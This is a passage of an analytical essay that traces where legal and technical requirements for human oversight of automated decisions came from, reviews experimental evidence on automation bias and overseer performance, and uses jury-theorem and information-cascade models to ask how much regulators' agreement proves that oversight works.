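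The liaison list also includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, alongside industry groups such as MedTech Europe and the Cloud Security Alliance. It doesn't show how many of the experts who write the drafts come from industry, because liaison organisations are not the national delegations and ISO's page doesn't give the experts' employers. Companies could supply most of a working group even though the liaison list looks fairly broad. Industry's share matters because companies have good reason to prefer an oversight duty that they can meet with a button and a training manual.

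### Engineering as a separate origin

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person starts an automated process, monitors it and steps in when necessary. Human factors, or ergonomics, is the wider study of how people work with equipment. Fitts's 1951 list of human and machine tasks and Bainbridge's 1983 warning about automation both belong to this tradition. Fitts wrote 27 years before the French law on automated decisions, and neither author aimed to protect personal data or dignity.

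TS 8200 seems to descend from this tradition. Its vocabulary of states and control transfers comes from engineering, and an engineer could work out that a dangerous machine needs an override without having read any privacy statutes. There is therefore a good case that the duty to make systems that someone can interrupt arose independently of privacy law.

The case for a duty to involve a human is weaker. A retailer's summary of ISO/IEC's specification refers to "human or external oversight", so the controller need not be a person. If an automatic brake responds in a fifth of a second and a driver needs six seconds, the brake is the better choice on engineering grounds. The European draft has a heading on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, which suggests that its drafters recognise this limit.

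Lessons from control engineering also don't transfer easily to decisions about people. A driver can see when a car is leaving its lane. If software refuses 1,000 loans and 30 of the refusals are mistakes, those 30 may look exactly like the rest, so a loan officer with a reliable override may never use it on the right file. Evidence that people can safely take over a machine is therefore weak support for human review of credit or job applications.

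The move from TS 8200 to ISO/IEC 42105 probably reflects policy as well as engineering. The earlier title refers to controllability, and the later one to human oversight, the term used in the EU expert group's guidelines and in the Act. The later project began more than two years after the Commission proposed Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicted that Article 14 and "broader international governance perspectives" would inform part of both the European and the international work. This prediction fits the change of vocabulary, though it was made while the texts were still in development.

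SC 42 has access to human factors expertise. It can read the documents of ISO's ergonomics committee, though that committee isn't on the list of those that can read SC 42's. It also has three projects on human-machine teaming, covering a general framework, use cases and practical implementation. ISO says the implementation document will contain requirements for organisations that put such teams into operation. In June 2026 two of the three were only registered projects, while the guidance on oversight was already a final draft. A committee that started from human factors might have put the teaming projects first, although standards often advance at different speeds for administrative reasons.

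### The evidence the public can't see

The European draft has a bibliography on page 29, but the free table of contents doesn't show its entries. DIN sells the full text from €105.20 and the ISO/IEC draft from €74.40. A member of the public who relies on DIN can't check whether the drafters cite experiments on overseers or only laws and other standards without paying or joining a committee. BSI offered the European draft for reading and comment on its website, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* comment page once showed four comments. National committees send in their own comments, so a small number of public ones doesn't mean that few experts examined the draft.

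Even a full bibliography wouldn't show that a psychology paper changed a requirement, because standards cite many documents for definitions or compatibility. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), another draft from the same committee, the first numbered reference is the AI Act itself. To trace a paper's influence, a researcher would need the committee's working documents, and those on SC 42's page require a user account.

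The heading on testing for automation bias is the best reason to think that the European draft could add evidence. A provider might mix 20 known mistakes into 200 loan files and count how many the reviewers catch. If they approve 15 of the 20, the provider has measured a failure and can try a different interface. The Commission had no such measurements when it proposed Article 14, and repeating these tests across many products would begin to supply them.

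How much they supply depends on details the heading does not specify, such as whether providers must test real users, whether there is a pass mark, and whether anyone outside the company sees the results. Providers also normally test a product before customers use it. Reviewers who catch 15 mistakes in a quiet laboratory may catch far fewer at the end of a long shift.

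## What research on human overseers shows, and whether lawmakers used it

Psychologists were measuring how often people miss a machine's mistakes long before standards committees considered requiring such tests. Their results are mostly discouraging, though overseers do well under some conditions. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared this evidence with the policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that most people lack the ability these policies assume.

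### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of software used by governments. They were 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American software. One scores the risk posed by criminal defendants. The other, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps child welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate. Green found the documents by searching for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, following up academic articles and news stories, and looking for material on the two kinds of software.

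Green then read each document for its central principle and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Where it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | Only in laws and bills | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Mostly in documents on the American software | Canada requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
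| Require meaningful human input | 7 | Mostly in guidance | Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when facial recognition informs important decisions |

Twelve of the laws and bills that restrict solely automated decisions also let people ask for human intervention afterwards.

Green noticed that the documents within each group use very similar words, and compared this to how recent privacy laws follow the GDPR or California's privacy act. Some of the similarity comes from the method, because Green built each group around a central word or phrase. Much of the rest comes from copying, since 11 of the 20 documents in the largest group are the GDPR, nine national laws that implement it, and an EU directive that applies similar limits to the police.

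The sample also isn't random and probably leaves out governments that rejected human oversight, so the share of documents that take each approach can't be generalised to all governments. Green finished the paper before the EU adopted the AI Act and before the two OMB memos, the UK's 2025 reform and Colorado's AI laws.

Green mainly criticizes policymakers for appealing to human rights and dignity while rarely citing evidence that human oversight protects them. When policymakers do mention research, they usually express doubts, especially about people relying too much on software. Green's examples are the Commission's draft of the AI Act, the ICO's 2020 guidance, and Engstrom and colleagues' report on American agencies. Green doesn't count how many documents cite research, so "rarely" is a judgement from reading them. The criticism also fits the later rules, several of which warn against over-reliance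 without citing a study in which a similar rule reduced it.

Green concludes from this that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed software look safe to use. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does has to be accurate, which a judge's discretion can't ensure.

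### Catching errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they follow its advice when other information shows it is wrong. Skitka and colleagues had described both by 1999. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey reported that experts make these errors too, and that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Much of this older research concerned fields such as aviation.

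*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like the arrangement in many human oversight mandates.

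On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

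One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows that human involvement can make an AI's decisions worse or better. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At those rates, giving people the final decision would raise the number of mistakes per 1,000 reviews from 270 to 310. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%, which would cut the mistakes per 1,000 pictures from 270 to 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

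Whether a human oversight rule improves decisions depends on what would happen without it. If staff at a benefits office would otherwise decide alone, advice from software will probably improve their decisions. If the office would otherwise leave the decisions to the software, giving a human the final say helps when people are better at the task than the software and tends to do harm when they aren't. Organisations often buy software because they believe it outperforms their staff, so cases where oversight does harm may be common. The averages are a rough guide because results varied enormously between experiments and most researchers used their own test platforms, not real workplaces.

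Newer studies confirm that people still follow bad advice. In the summer of 2025, researchers tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, offered them optional advice from ChatGPT on six fictional patients. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice offered to some of the doctors, chosen at random. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped, but flawed advice still lowered scores after 20 hours of training. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, but this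 matters less because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger experiment, in which 2,784 people used an AI's suggestions to label data. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. A safeguard that Green found in some agencies also adds effort, because staff must justify any override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software the easiest choice.

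Experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had paid online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The doctors in Pakistan were also experts doing a familiar task, though with invented patients.

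Evidence from real workplaces is just as mixed. A 2020 study by Fussey and Murray, which Green cites, found that police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

The largest difference comes from Michigan, where a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when a human reviewed the case. Review seems to have helped a great deal, but cases were not assigned at random, so the reviewers may have had easier ones. An error rate of 44% is also weak support for human oversight.

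### Correcting unfair outcomes

People might also expect an overseer to notice when software treats a group unfairly. The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this with people who do such work for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted how well an applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

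Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had advice from the fair AI, some had advice from the generic AI, and the rest had no AI. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

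The warning made no measurable difference, since participants followed the two versions equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI, which favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Human oversight therefore did not stop the software's bias from reaching the final decisions.

But even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following either version of the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Overseers can apparently ignore most of a system's useful advice and still be influenced by its prejudice. The stakes were only a few euros, so the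 effects may be larger or smaller in real hiring.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system but does not explain when they should.

Studies of real American cases, cited by Green, found that judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and detained them instead. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Judges have to weigh things the score leaves out, so detaining someone against the software's advice isn't necessarily a mistake. A racial gap between people with the same score is harder to defend, though their cases may differ in other ways.

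Policymakers often propose explanations as a remedy, but older studies give little support for them. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. A newer experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), reports a better result for explanations that specifically address fairness. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is imperfect because agreeing with a correct recommendation isn't bias.

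### Reviewing a decision on appeal

The UK's 2025 reform, Colorado's act and the federal memo M-25-21 all rely on a human to review a decision after someone objects. Researchers have studied this kind of review much less. Green argues that it protects people poorly, but cites no experiment on appeals.

Part of Green's argument is that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. In Michigan, MIDAS sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they failed to reply, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Even a good reviewer would have made no difference to someone who never saw the questionnaire.

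Green also argues that reviewers will rarely improve the decisions they do see, because people are bad at judging when software is wrong. This claim is less certain because it relies on experiments in which people saw the software's advice before deciding. A reviewer hearing appeals, by contrast, sees only the cases that were appealed and may have new evidence.

Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Only one file in 20 contains a mistake, so an employee who checks every refusal may soon stop looking closely. If that employee catches a fifth of the mistakes, 10 people get their loans. Now suppose the employee checks only appeals, and 100 people appeal, including 30 of those wrongly refused. Many send new payslips. Almost one file in three contains a mistake, and the payslips help show which. If the employee catches 80% of these mistakes, 24 people get their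 loans.

Review on request would then do better than routine checking, although the 20 wrongly refused people who didn't appeal would get nothing. Routine checking would do better if fewer people appealed or the reviewer were less careful. These numbers are invented, and lawmakers who chose between the two duties had no real ones.

### Conditions that help

Overseers also do better if they form their own opinion before seeing the software's, according to two studies Green cites. But they then have to do most of the work the software was supposed to save them.

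Another approach is to combine separate judgements instead of having one person approve or reject the machine's. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone. The doctors and the models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out. An overseer who sees the machine's answer first may start to make the same mistakes as the machine and lose this advantage.

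Dividing the work might help too. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which people and AI each did a separate part of a task. The combination did slightly better than either alone, but with so few experiments, this could be chance.

Practice and information don't reliably help people oversee algorithms. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. People can be good overseers in other settings, according to the article, for example when they take over from a self-driving car in danger or spot factual errors in a chatbot's answers. In both cases the person can see or look up what is wrong, whereas a loan officer reading an application usually can't check whether the applicant would repay.

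### What lawmakers could have known

The dates show which findings each group of lawmakers could have used.

| Rule | Research that already existed | Research that came later |
|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Fitts's list of human and machine tasks (1951) | Bainbridge's warning about automation (1983) |
| EU directive, 1995 | Bainbridge | Skitka and colleagues on automation bias (1999) |
| GDPR, 2016 | Skitka and colleagues; Parasuraman and Manzey's review (2010) | Fussey and Murray's study of London police (2020) |
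| Draft AI Act, 2021 | Fussey and Murray; De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) | Green (2022) |
| M-24-10 and the final AI Act, 2024 | Green; Crootof and colleagues (2023) | Publication of Vaccaro and colleagues in a journal (October 2024) |
| M-25-21 and the UK Act, 2025 | Vaccaro and colleagues; Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) | The trial with doctors in Pakistan (summer 2025) |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, 2026 | The trial in Pakistan; *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The parole experiment (November 2026) |

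The French legislators of 1978 could not have used experiments on human overseers, because nobody had run them yet. But when the EU renewed its limit on solely automated decisions in 2016, its lawmakers could have used Parasuraman and Manzey's review, published six years earlier, of the evidence that people defer to machines even when they have the final say.

Later lawmakers took some account of this research, but their remedies for over-reliance were awareness in the AI Act, training in M-24-10 and an instruction to reviewers in Colorado's act. Parasuraman and Manzey had reported in 2010 that training and instructions don't eliminate the bias. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had ordered that judges receive a written warning about the weaknesses of risk scores. In a more direct test from 2021, cited by Crootof and colleagues, Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that such warnings had limited effects.

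The EU had the best opportunity to use new findings, because some of them came from inside the Commission. In February 2023, the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) called for tests of human oversight and wrote that nobody should rely on it where it fails to prevent harm. That summer, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran its experiment with the 1,411 professionals. In March 2024, after the negotiators had settled the text, the Commission's researchers quoted Article 14 in EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) and asked whether human oversight of AI decisions was enough to ensure fairness.

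In January 2025, Gaudeul and colleagues summarised their findings in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, which called for more than human checks. Ten months later, the Commission proposed postponing Article 14 but left its wording unchanged. One experiment on hiring and lending wouldn't justify rewriting a rule that covers many other uses, but it might have justified guidance on when to override a system, which the participants had asked for, or a duty to monitor the results of human and AI decisions together, which the researchers recommended.

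### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

One reply to Green is that lawmakers may want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human can play in an automated decision, and correcting mistakes is only one. A human can also take over when a system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, or deliberately slow the process. The remaining roles are to preserve jobs, help people use the system, and show that somebody has done something about automation.

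An oversight rule can serve one purpose and fail at another. If a reviewer corrects only two of 50 wrongful refusals but explains each refusal clearly, applicants at least learn enough to decide whether to challenge theirs. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. Legal scholars often defend oversight on similar grounds. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, notes that specialists frequently describe the purpose of oversight as preserving human autonomy.

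These reasons still require the human to do something. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) examine systems in which a human appears to decide but the machine really does. They argue that this confuses the people affected, can injure their dignity, and deprives them of a meaningful chance to contest the decision. The public also finds it harder to debate whether a decision should be automated when a human seems to make it.

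The accountability defence has a similar weakness, because someone who can't change an outcome may still get the blame for it. After the Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed poor work by the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green points out that the chief's and the companies' own decisions had given the investigators that system.

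This reply can support Article 22 of the GDPR, but it gives much weaker support to Article 14 of the AI Act, whose main aim is to reduce risks. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify what they want the human to do, which makes it impossible to judge whether adding a human has achieved anything.

### Poor overseers or poorly designed systems

Another reply is that human oversight fails because of how organisations set it up. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers see a weakness in a machine and add a person to compensate for it, assuming that the strengths of the two will add up. The same assumption underlies Fitts's list of 1951. In practice, adding a person creates new ways to fail. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found that the automated flight control system had a design flaw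 and that the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it.

Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people, software and organisation, and they point to American industries where this already happens. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear regulator began requiring certain applicants for new reactors to design control rooms around research on human performance. Its guidelines for reviewing these designs now run to 563 pages and cover screens, alarms and workstations. Makers of some medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. By comparison, the oversight clause in M-25-21 is two sentences long. Crootof and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what not to do.

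Recent research supports the view that overseers' working conditions matter. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job a critical but overlooked part of oversight. The experiment with 2,784 people fits this view, since participants left mistakes uncorrected when correcting them took a little extra effort.

Green agrees that better design could help but leaves open how much. An organisation usually adopts software because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. Green adds that even a perfect overseer would not make an unjust use of software acceptable, and might make that use harder to oppose.

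Vaccaro and colleagues' results give each side some support. Explanations and confidence scores, two of the most popular design features, made no significant difference on average. But people improved on the AI's results when they were better than it at the task, so human oversight isn't futile in general. The design argument is most convincing for tasks where people have knowledge the software lacks, as a caseworker who has visited a family may. It is weakest where both have the same few facts and the software uses them better.

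Before an agency used an algorithm in important decisions, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that its staff could oversee it. The agency would run the experiments first with members of the public and then with the people who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. None of the 41 policies in the survey required such a test of people and software together.

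Testing human oversight would be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that such tests need experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests when the software or staff change. A large benefits agency could probably afford this. A small lender that buys its software would need the supplier to do most of the testing, but the supplier can't test oversight under the lender's workload.

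## How much the agreement proves and how robust the shared rule is

All six cases require some form of human oversight, but most of their drafters worked from an earlier text. The table applies the five questions for telling learning from copying. "Research" here means research on how well people supervise machines.

| Case | Reasons or sources the authors gave | Research available? | Borrowed wording | Shared people or institutions | Changed after new findings? |
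|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on solely automated decisions, from France to the GDPR | Dignity, responsibility, fear of deferring to computers | Hardly any in 1978; plenty by 2016 | EU drafts follow the French law | France pressed for the EU rule | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An EU expert group's guidelines | Yes | The white paper before it repeats the guidelines | A group member was lead author of the supporting study | No; delayed for other reasons |
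| UK reform, 2025 | Growth, legal costs, consultation replies | Yes | From the GDPR and EU guidelines | The UK regulator belonged to the EU body that wrote the guidelines | No |
| US federal memos | Earlier orders and policies, but no research on reviewers | Yes | From a White House blueprint, then from memo to memo | One office issued both memos | No; the mention of automation bias disappeared |
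| Colorado and California | No finding that review works | Yes | Near-identical lists of exempt tools | One senator sponsored both Colorado acts | Colorado defined review more closely, for unclear reasons |
| Technical standards | Bibliography not free to read | Yes | The European draft follows Article 14 | The same German and British committees handle both drafts | Too early to tell |

### Two origins, perhaps three

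The French law of 1978 is the clearest independent origin of the human oversight rule, because its drafters probably had no foreign rule to copy. American due process is a plausible second origin, although the documents show only a modest link between it and later rules on human review. Engineering is a plausible third, since designers of dangerous machines had their own reasons to let a person stop the machines.

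The other texts mostly combine or adapt these ideas, so a reasonable estimate is that the six cases have two independent origins, with a range of one to three. There is one origin if American drafters took human review mainly from European ideas and the standards committees took human oversight mainly from the AI Act. There are three if both traditions would have produced their rules without European influence.

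Even if the shared rule has three origins, they support different duties. The French law limited solely automated decisions, due process supports review on request, and engineering supports designs that a person can interrupt. Each duty has one likely origin and perhaps a second, so counting all three origins toward any one duty overstates its support.

### What a majority can prove

In 1785 Condorcet showed how agreement can be strong evidence. His jury theorem covers a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that one voter's success or failure is independent of another's. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time,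 the majority is right about 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein applied the theorem to foreign law in *The Law of Other States* (2006). They argued that a court can learn something from a rule many other states have adopted if three conditions hold. The states' choices must reflect private information, meaning what each state itself knows or believes about the rule's merits. The states must be similar enough that a good rule in one would be good in another. They must also have decided independently.

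Human oversight mandates do badly on all three. When an EU country limited solely automated decisions because a directive required it to, this revealed little about the country's own judgement. The situations also differ, since a federal agency ending benefits and a shop refusing a credit card may need different kinds of review. Most of the drafters also had an earlier text to refer to.

The theorem also needs a question with a correct answer, such as whether reviewers reduce the number of wrongful refusals. It is more disputed whether there is a correct answer about people being owed a human decision, so the calculations below apply only to the claim that oversight works.

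Suppose an observer initially thinks human oversight is as likely to work as not. Suppose each regulator adopts the rule with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't. Each independent adoption then multiplies the odds that the rule works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

| What the observer sees | Odds that the rule works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One adoption | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| One adoption that four others copy | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
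| Two independent adoptions | 2.25 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Three independent adoptions | 3.4 to 1 | 0.77 |
| Five independent adoptions | 7.6 to 1 | 0.88 |

The four copies add no evidence that the rule works, because those regulators would have adopted it either way. With one to three independent origins, the probability that the rule works is between 0.60 and 0.77, a generous estimate because the origins concern different duties. The inputs are invented, but other plausible inputs would also give the copies no weight.

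An independent rejection counts as much as an adoption. If two more regulators had examined the rule and turned it down, the five adoptions would give 0.77 instead of 0.88. Rejections are easy to miss because they produce no statute. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty left out the French rule, for example, though not necessarily because its drafters doubted that it worked.

### Correlated judgements

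In practice, regulators usually copy some things and think about others. A standard way to allow for this is to calculate the effective number of judgements:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judgements and r is their average correlation, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Six judgements with a correlation of 0.8 count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2. With a correlation of 0.4, they count as two. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a thousand regulators would count as less than 1.25.

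The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits it to Kish (1965). Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Researchers now use the formula to check panels of AI models that grade other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten such graders had an average error correlation of about 0.21, so a unanimous verdict counted as only 3.5 independent verdicts.

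Researchers can measure that correlation for AI graders because the graders judge hundreds of answers. Each regulator makes only one decision about human oversight, so any value of r for regulators is a guess based on the drafting history. A correlation of 0.4 would match the estimate of two origins, while someone who doubts that American due process or engineering contributed much would choose a value like 0.8.

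The effective number can also mislead because it ignores how the judgements depend on each other. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes a model in which, with probability r, everyone copies a single judgement, and otherwise each decides alone. Suppose six regulators behave this way with r at 0.4, and all six adopt the rule. The effective number of judgements is two, which would imply a probability of 0.69 that the rule works. The copying model gives only 0.62, because six regulators are much more likely to agree by copying than by separately reaching the same answer.

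Unanimity therefore proves less than it seems to. *Courts of Many Minds* (2011), which applies the jury theorem to constitutional law, makes a similar point about large majorities. A huge number of independent voters who are each right 51% of the time will produce a very narrow majority that is very likely to be right, but if most voters follow one mistaken opinion leader, they will produce a landslide for the wrong answer.

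People can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Voters who never meet may share evidence, concepts or methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns against assuming that secret ballots make their judgements independent. Dietrich and List (2004) examined shared evidence in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, adding jurors doesn't help, because they will all see the same misleading evidence.

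Suppose the evidence regulators share points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each regulator interprets it correctly 90% of the time. One regulator is then right 66% of the time, including a few cases where the evidence is misleading but the regulator misreads it and reaches the right answer. The majority of five regulators is right almost 70% of the time, and adding more regulators can't raise that above 70%. The expert group's guidelines were the shared evidence for Article 14 and the European standard. Even the French legislators and the American judges may have shared an everyday belief that an attentive person will notice a serious mistake.

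When nobody knows how strongly the sources are correlated, the most cautious approach is to rely on just one. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) proves that this gives the best guaranteed result when there are two possible actions and two possible states of the world. An observer who followed this approach would stop at 0.60. That is probably too strict here, since we can partly tell from the drafting records who copied whom.

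### How sensible copying can lock in a mistake

A government that copies others may be acting reasonably, yet a series of such decisions can leave every government with a bad rule. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which people choose in turn, seeing what earlier people chose but not what they knew. In an information cascade, people ignore their own information because the earlier choices outweigh it.

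Suppose each government privately commissions a study of human oversight that reaches the right conclusion 60% of the time. The first government's study is favourable, so it adopts the rule. The second can work out from that decision what the first study found. If its own study is also favourable, it adopts the rule too. If not, the two studies cancel out and it might as well toss a coin.

If the second government adopts too, the third sees two adoptions. Together they outweigh a single unfavourable study, so the third adopts regardless of what its own study found. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, so it is in the same position, as is every government after it.

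If oversight doesn't work, there is a 28% chance that the first two governments adopt it anyway and everyone else follows. Overall, the governments eventually settle on the right answer 63% of the time, hardly better than the 60% for a government deciding alone. If they published their studies, each new one would add to the evidence, and later governments would almost certainly choose correctly. The order of decisions also matters, because the second government immediately follows the first if the first is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest. According to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from deferring to senior ones.

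The history of the limit on solely automated decisions only partly fits this model. Very few countries followed France before 1995, and EU members then adopted the rule because they had to. The model better describes a country that later assumed the EU must have studied the question.

Cascades should also be easy to break, since they rest on so little information that one new public finding can change people's choices. Yet regulators kept adopting and renewing human oversight mandates after Green's 2022 review of the evidence against them. They may not have read it. But Bikhchandani and colleagues note that shared behaviour is much more stable when people face penalties for departing from it or dislike being different. Legal obligations, trade and a belief in human dignity could all keep the rule in place even when the evidence is against it.

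### When a copy is still good evidence

However, a copied rule can be well supported if the original was. Suppose the first regulator tested the rule so thoroughly that it would adopt it with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. That adoption alone would make the probability that the rule works 0.90, slightly more than the 0.88 from five independent but poorly informed regulators. Twenty copies would leave that probability unchanged.

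A regulator can also add information by checking the rules it borrows, so its adoption of a borrowed rule can still count as evidence. If it would accept a borrowed rule 90% of the time when the rule works and 70% of the time when it doesn't, its acceptance raises the probability that the rule works from 0.60 to 0.66.

The reply depends on finding a well-informed source, and none of the six cases has a very good one, because no regulator is known to have tested whether overseers correct mistakes. Engineers had the most practical experience, so the argument is strongest for designs that let someone stop a machine when it visibly fails.

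Research on overseers is now a much better guide than the number of laws, because it measures what people do with a machine's advice.

### Working, surviving and failing together

A rule can be called robust because it works, because it survives political change, or because one failure would not affect every jurisdiction at once. It can be robust in one sense but not another.

Human oversight depends heavily on overseers noticing and correcting a machine's mistakes. If they failed to, routine checking would lose most of its value. Review on request would keep more, since people who object can supply new facts. A stop control would still help when software was obviously failing, for instance by rejecting everyone, and a named official could still answer for the decision. Green also sees a problem that better training and design would not solve. Governments want software for its consistency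 and human overseers for their flexibility, but they rarely say which should prevail, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether a particular override was a success.

The rule has been politically durable, surviving a British proposal to abolish it, a hostile new administration in Washington and the repeal of Colorado's first AI act. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes how much else changed in American policy, including a new mandate for the federal institute that evaluates AI models.

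But in Britain, Washington and Colorado, the rule survived partly because it became easier to satisfy. Its durability is useful only if the rule works, because its popularity will make it harder to replace if it doesn't.

The more alike the rules are, the more likely they are to fail together. Suppose oversight has a 30% chance of failing in each of three jurisdictions. All three will fail together 2.7% of the time if the failures are unrelated, but 30% of the time if all three rules depend on the same doubtful assumption. The average number of failures is 0.9 in both cases, but when identical rules fail, no jurisdiction has a working alternative that the others can copy.

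Shared software may also cause human oversight to fail in several jurisdictions at once. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns about monoculture, in which one or a few AI models become dominant and a subtle flaw in them appears everywhere. For example, employers in Berlin, London and Denver might all screen applicants with the same model, which marks down people who took time off to care for a relative. If reviewers in all three cities tend to trust its scores, they will wrongly reject such applicants under three different legal systems.

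### Mistakes that spread through common standards

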